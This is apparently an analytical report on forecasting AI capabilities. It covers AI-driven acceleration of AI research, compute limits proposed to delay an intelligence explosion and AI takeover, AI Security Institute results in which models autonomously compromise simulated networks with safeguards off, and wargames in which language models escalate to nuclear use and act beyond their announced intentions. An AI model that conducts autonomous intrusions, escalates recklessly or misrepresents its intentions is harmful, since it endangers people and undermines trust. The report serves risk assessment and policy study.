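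A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the biggest model too little data. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised R² to 0.949.

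The check covers about four orders of magnitude in compute but only two families of models. It also tests only γ, while the forecasts also assume that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve.

Whitfill and colleagues also inferred from γ that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI thinks that much of this progress may come from methods like the transformer, which help more at larger scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gain from existing methods, and growth in the horizon would slow by more than the formula predicts.

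### How long a slowdown would delay the milestones

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget up to 2030, in which compute grows at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. To forecast each year's horizon growth, they multiplied that year's projected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

On the old trend, models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay this milestone by seven years.

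A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after it begins. Suppose that the rate of horizon growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that had been due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late. High reliability is a harder milestone, so a slowdown would affect armed forces that insist on it more than a company that is content to run a model several times and discard its failures.

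The flattening in the Llama data could make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grew, the curve fit the data slightly better (R² of 0.972), and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

But the dates of 2029 and 2033 both assume the seven-month doubling time. If the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and continues to do so, models reach one-month tasks in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Training compute did not start growing faster when reasoning models appeared, so the faster trend also implies that the ratio Whitfill and colleagues treat as constant has changed. A new training method may have produced a one-time gain, after which the horizon would again grow in the old proportion to compute, from a higher level. Alternatively, something other than compute may now determine how fast the horizon grows.

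### The assumption about research labour

The equation for algorithmic progress includes experimental compute but not the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues made this choice partly for simplicity and partly because compute may be what limits research. They acknowledge that it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to build better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Their forecast applies only until such a process starts, if it does.

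Another version of the model includes both labour and experimental compute, with labour given twice the weight. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly. If AI made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year while compute grew fivefold, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 30% under the same equation.

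Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that experts disagree widely about whether a shortage of compute would stop such a feedback loop. They note that an explosive loop could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries. An explosive loop would also weaken the case for using chip supply to predict when strategic dangers will arise.

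### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

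METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also considered a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times plausible. The earlier period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this acceleration is mostly in addition to the one Epoch AI found.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

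Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. METR did not try the unreleased models. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did learn when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, a date outsiders do not normally see. A foreign government that tracks public releases would therefore notice an acceleration late.

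METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

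Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it warned that much of this material had more than one plausible reading. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it does not accept compensation for its evaluations. This makes METR's overall judgement more credible, but other teams still cannot repeat the analysis.

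The public and private accounts differed. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

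### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. A METR researcher guessed in a July note (METR, 2026) that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an example with a smaller speedup, in which engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of progress.

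Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same steps to METR's finding. If algorithms and training compute each contribute half of ordinary progress, and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experimental compute are equally important to finding better algorithms, and experimental compute also grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

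Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour than reaching it. Cotra's final guess is a speed-up of around tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported a similar speed-up, twelvefold, from their internal models, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as AI helping as much as if every employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes a speed-up of that size as very unlikely for Claude Mythos.

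There is little experimental evidence on how much AI assistance speeds up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI assistants on a single task with a clear score, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger, and the gain across a whole research job could be smaller.

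### Tadepalli's reply: compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but developers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

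software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Suppose that AI doubles it. With R&D compute unchanged, software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company doubles R&D compute as well, that contributes another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and the two together double the speed of progress. The extra compute makes a large difference to how much labour a given acceleration requires:

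| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed if R&D compute is unchanged | Labour needed if R&D compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 3× | 7.4× | 3× |

Cotra's estimate corresponds roughly to the middle column. If Tadepalli is right, METR's finding is compatible with a much smaller gain in labour, and Anthropic may be further from automating research than the headline figure suggests.

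Under the formula, when labour and compute rise equally, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI labour accounts for 44% and R&D compute for 36%, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

This depends on whether Anthropic could add compute cheaply enough. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli concedes that extra compute probably gets more expensive as a company diverts it from training or customers. If the marginal cost of compute rose 2.5 times with each doubling, Anthropic would add much less, and AI labour would get about 80% of the joint credit under the formula.

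Tadepalli's explanation requires Anthropic's R&D compute to have risen above its earlier trend. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it did, and public spending figures cannot settle the question. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* measures the company's total spending, including the cost of serving customers. If that spending was already growing fourfold per year before October 2025, the growth rate does not show a rise above the earlier trend.

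The split is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought the additional compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably attribute the whole effect to AI. The split still matters for policy because a government can restrict compute more easily than researchers' use of AI.

### What would happen if R&D compute stopped growing

If regulators froze a company's R&D compute at its present level, algorithmic progress in the model by Whitfill and colleagues would gradually fade and the time horizon would eventually stop growing. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would continue as long as AI kept adding research labour, though each gain in labour would achieve less than if compute grew with it. Halving R&D compute would slow software progress by 27%, and labour would have to rise 1.8-fold to compensate. Because AI systems that do research also run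 on chips, a broad limit on compute could reduce labour too.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of superhuman AI, includes the feedback loop in its forecasting model. Effective compute determines an AI system's general capability, which determines both the system's time horizon and how much it speeds up AI research. Faster research produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute.

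Whether a loop like this can accelerate on fixed hardware depends on how much extra research labour better algorithms provide. According to the labour version of the equations by Whitfill and colleagues, if AI did all the research, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would roughly have to almost triple the useful labour for progress to accelerate. If the doubling only let the same chips run twice as many copies of the same model, progress would slow down. But better algorithms also make each copy more capable, so the labour could triple or more. Nobody has measured this well enough to know whether AI research would meet the threshold.

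The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of limiting the compute used for capabilities R&D. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and shift most of their compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities R&D. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by about a year.

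A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting R&D's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces its R&D compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, its R&D compute returns to the old level in just over a year. A one-time cut therefore causes a roughly fixed delay, whereas the delay from slower growth keeps getting longer. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up more durable controls.

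## Controlled tests: cyber attack and simulated crises

METR's time horizons come mostly from civilian software work. Among military skills, researchers have measured progress best in cyber attack. The work takes place entirely on computers, so testers can give every new model the same targets, reset them after each attempt and check automatically whether the attack succeeded, which they cannot do for submarine hunting. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) suggests that AI may affect cyber conflict earlier and more than other fields because training a model and using it for cyber work are closely linked.

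### How the UK institute measures progress

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, has adapted METR's method to cyber attack. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It measures horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%, which makes them shorter.

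The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 16 minutes on tasks like those in the set, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute uses that limit to keep old and new models comparable. The limit is low by current standards, since the institute allows up to 100 million tokens when it tests models on whole networks. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon for them.

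In November 2025, the institute estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, a figure that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an upper bound. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Getting from 16-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about 7.2 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, models would get there in mid-2030 at the older rate and in mid-2028 at the newer one.

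Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The size of the gap is hard to measure because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. The institute does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

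The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that the institute calculates from METR's software results at the same 80% threshold. The human times are weaker evidence because the institute has few of them for the six longest tasks.

### Other estimates of the pace

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, applied METR's method to cyber attack, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. The method estimates a model's 50% horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that this horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude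 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours.

The estimates agree better on how fast models are improving than on how capable they are. In an earlier estimate from June 2025, Sean Peters, whose work led to the founding of Lyptus, found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months (Peters 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). The AI Security Institute put the 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. That is a tenfold difference, or about 17 months of progress at Peters's rate. Peters used different tasks and gave models only one attempt at each, which may explain much of the gap. A forecast of when models will reach a particular skill level can therefore be wrong by more than a year because of the choice of test alone.

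Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks the jump in early 2026 by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and extending the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. This supports the institute's finding, but the two are not fully independent because the index includes some of the institute's tests.

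Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model exploits flaws that are already known. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new ones. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using it, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily audited, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Other AI tools had reportedly scanned curl already, and Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

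### Attacks on whole networks

In a real intrusion, an attacker must link many such steps and recover when one fails. To test this, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

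The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run used more tokens and reached step 22. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and about 14 hours for the whole attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives around 20 hours for a 32-step network of this kind, so such human baselines can be imprecise.

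In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. By the end of the year, the institute had moved on to a much harder network, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Runs in which it completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
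| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The test range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In its earlier ranges, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. It left no such route in Zero Energy, added stronger security controls and had experts review the design.

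The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen before in its cyber ranges.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated controls, but no security team was watching it. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials but began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less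 to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which may have made their task harder.

All twelve runs succeeded, but the sample is also small. The true success rate on this network could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, and other networks might be much harder. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, Zero Energy. Some press coverage compared that time with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, but it doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

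Still, the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the test's design, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The agency acted on the demonstration almost at once, before anyone had shown that the same attack would work on a defended network.

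Harder tests remain. The security company Irregular has a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model's results follow the difficulty grades closely. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Using these grades to predict which challenges a model will solve next would therefore be risky.

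### More training, longer reasoning or better tools?

The source of these gains matters for a forecast based on compute. If they come from larger training runs, a slowdown in training compute would delay further gains, but if they come from longer reasoning or better software around the model, an attacker could improve results without waiting for a new model.

On The Last Ones, newer models made a bigger difference than a tenfold increase in tokens. With the budget fixed at ten million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose almost sixfold in the eighteen months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

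Training compute, algorithms and post-training can all change from one model to the next, and developers do not publish enough for anyone to separate their effects. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained in its largest run so far, did. Scale may explain that difference. However, GPT-6.2 Astra followed about two months later and solved the network for about 60% less, and the tests do not show how much of either improvement came from extra training compute.

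Mythos Preview provides some evidence that a model can improve a lot without getting bigger. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, saved partway through development, from the one that Anthropic gave to outside companies in April. The early version was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, so the later one gained roughly four or five months on the trend. Saved versions of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so the gain probably came from further training, which still uses compute but perhaps far less than a new pre-training run.

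Longer reasoning clearly matters too. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which the institute and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, the institute describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

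In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress, so the choice of token budget can shift the estimated date of a capability by that much.

In the institute's experiments, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which tended to get stuck. Better training therefore makes inference compute more useful, so the effects of training and longer reasoning cannot simply be added together. The institute limits tokens when it measures time horizons, which keeps longer runs from driving the trend but understates what newer models can do.

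Tools are the hardest factor to isolate. Testers run a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use other programs, keep track of its work and divide up a task. On a software engineering test in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, according to the AI Security Institute. The advantage has since shrunk, though perhaps only because the best scores are close to the maximum. For cyber attack, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, a study in which an automated search for better scaffolds made a large difference to an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute used the same type of scaffold for older and newer models, but still concluded that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

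People without expertise have benefited from newer models and tools. In research by the think tank RAND, novices and technically trained people given eight hours and chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025 still found the harder challenges very difficult. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them using AI agents. Access widened quickly, but because both the models and the tools changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

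Scale could also matter indirectly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports the institute's suggestion that cyber skill may be a by-product of general improvement in reasoning, coding and autonomy. If so, it would keep rising with effective compute even at a company that never trained its models for cyber attack. A direct test of scale would compare models that differ only in training compute, with the same scaffold and token budget. Whitfill and colleagues did something similar for software tasks with the Llama and Qwen families. The cyber tests described here instead compare finished products, which may differ in more than training compute.

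### What is missing when nobody defends the network

None of the institute's ranges had defenders who could notice an intrusion and respond. The results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. In the two older ranges, the attacker also started with access to the network. The institute plans to add active defences. It will also test models on Zero Energy from outside the network and from an existing foothold, so that it can assess breaking in separately from moving around once inside.

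These omissions matter a great deal for armed forces. A military attacker may need to stay hidden for months and then disable a particular system at a particular hour, and it may have only one chance. At $168 a run, a tester could attack Zero Energy almost 6,000 times for $1 million, but a real defender who caught the first attempt would change the network before the second.

Defenders will also have AI, so a shorter doubling time for attack skills is not enough to show which side gains. RAND points out that tests of attack alone leave out any help that AI gives defenders. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index deals specifically with defence. The companies that used Mythos Preview to search their own software were trying to fix flaws before attackers found them, so improving the same skill can make networks safer as well as more vulnerable. Lohn collected nine arguments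 from the literature that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A model that can break into a network may still give bad advice about whether to do so. Some researchers have therefore put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded whether they escalate. These experiments have no correct answers to score, so they show how models tend to act more than how skilled they are.

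*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two earlier studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's framing strongly affected their choices. Payne criticizes such studies because they typically use single decisions or simple payoffs, so the players have no chance to build a reputation or learn about each other.

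Payne, a scholar at King's College London, instead had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play longer games in pairs, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline.

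Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. Only the model whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

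The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear threats or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to full war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

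The more robust finding is that the models often used tactical nuclear weapons and never made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The game may also have contributed, because every match ended with a winner.

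Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It was cautious in open-ended games and lost every match against the other models, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175, roughly nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

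The models also misread each other in ways that would be dangerous in a real crisis. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the nuclear range it usually went further than announced. GPT-5.2 interpreted this as poor self-control. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear attack and won.

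### Do larger or newer models escalate more?

None of these three studies isolates the effect of model size. Payne's models came from three companies with different training methods, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were not their developers' largest models at the time. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the three models, was the most likely to use tactical nuclear weapons and the only one that never reached full nuclear war. With one model from each company, the results do not show whether age, size or training explains these differences.

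Some evidence hints that a model's developer affects its behavior more than its generation does. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by earlier models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative even when this put them at a disadvantage, and Claude was flexible. Payne sees striking parallels in the nuclear games. If such tendencies persist as a company's models grow, growth in compute will not by itself make AI advice more or less aggressive. In the nuclear games, however, a deadline could quickly reverse a cooperative tendency.

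Researchers could test the effect of size by running the same scenarios many times with several sizes of one model. They would also have to vary the deadline separately from the rest of the scenario. Until someone does this, a trend in compute is no basis for predicting whether future models will be more likely to escalate.

### Playing a leader and advising one

A model playing a president in a game may behave differently from one advising a real president. It may treat the game as fiction, in which dramatic choices have no real consequences. A real adviser would also answer to officials who could question or ignore it. In Payne's games, the models had to assess their opponent's credibility every turn, which may have encouraged them to treat the crisis as a contest. Framing and deadlines also have strong effects, so a small change in the set-up could produce a different escalation rate.

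Payne accepts that simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason. The case for running them anyway is that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for crisis decisions, while most earlier scholarship could only theorise about how models would behave. On this view, the simulations are most useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour, and much less useful for estimating how often it would recommend nuclear use in practice.

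GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended simulated crises, but in all eight of its appearances in crises with a deadline. An official who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have missed this difference.

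## Technical studies of whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

A model that gives a leader bad advice in a crisis could help start a nuclear war, but both sides could still retaliate. A more basic worry is that AI could take that ability away from one of them. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to undermine a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the systems the rival's leaders use to order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires back.

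Large general models would help with some of this work much more than with the rest:

| Task | Where general models could help | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Processing sonar data, combining sensors, research on new sensors | Sensors over vast areas of sea, and signals strong enough to detect |
| Finding mobile launchers | Combining images, intercepted signals and reports | Frequent satellite coverage, and weapons that arrive before the launchers move |
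| Disabling command systems | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Access to protected networks, and weapons that can reach bunkers and aircraft |
| Missile defence | Predicting flight paths, designing interceptors | Thousands of interceptors, and data on the rival's decoys |

### RAND's workshops on 2040

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, mostly from nuclear security and AI. Overall, the participants agreed that AI had significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040. RAND had chosen 2040 as the horizon for the discussion, so the date was not the participants' estimate of when this would happen.

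In one workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, thought that states could prevent this by fooling the AI, since small, deliberate changes to an image can make a recognition system misread it.

Geist and Lohn describe three camps. "Complacents" expect AI to change little, because they think the data are too poor and the decoys too good for even advanced AI to find everything. "Alarmists" reply that a tracking system only has to look effective to frighten a rival. "Subversionists" focus on tricking AI, which could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A state has less to fear if it can fool its rival's tracking system, but it may be tempted to strike if it thinks it can fool its rival's early-warning system.

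The workshops took place five years before ChatGPT, so the participants' views on what machines can learn are dated. The physical obstacles they discussed have changed much less.

### Finding submarines

One missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous for an attacker. Seawater blocks radar, so submarines are found mainly by sound, and modern ones are very quiet. In 2009, a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

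Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that better algorithms can improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines but cannot remove it. Passive sonar listens for submarines without revealing its own position, and its software must classify sounds thousands or millions of times an hour. If it makes a million classifications an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000, it produces ten false alarms an hour, while a real submarine might not come within range for weeks. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the faint signals.

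Submarines also move. A searcher could find a stationary one by sweeping the area in strips, but a moving one may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for random search, the probability of finding it by time t is

1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The probability is 63% after one such period and 95% after three, and it never reaches 100%. The attacker must then keep track of the submarine until the strike.

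Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI applied to passive sonar, and concludes that only the last of these new technologies can improve detection. The gains from AI are gradual, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Others expect more from sensors that do not rely on sound. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that networks of intelligent machines will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of radar and laser satellites. Radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake in certain conditions, and lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones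 would then follow each submarine.

Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect wakes, but sees no available evidence that it can reliably find and track missile submarines in the open ocean. These submarines can travel deep and slowly, which sharply reduces their effect on the surface. Settling the disagreement over radar detection would require measurements at sea, even with a larger language model.

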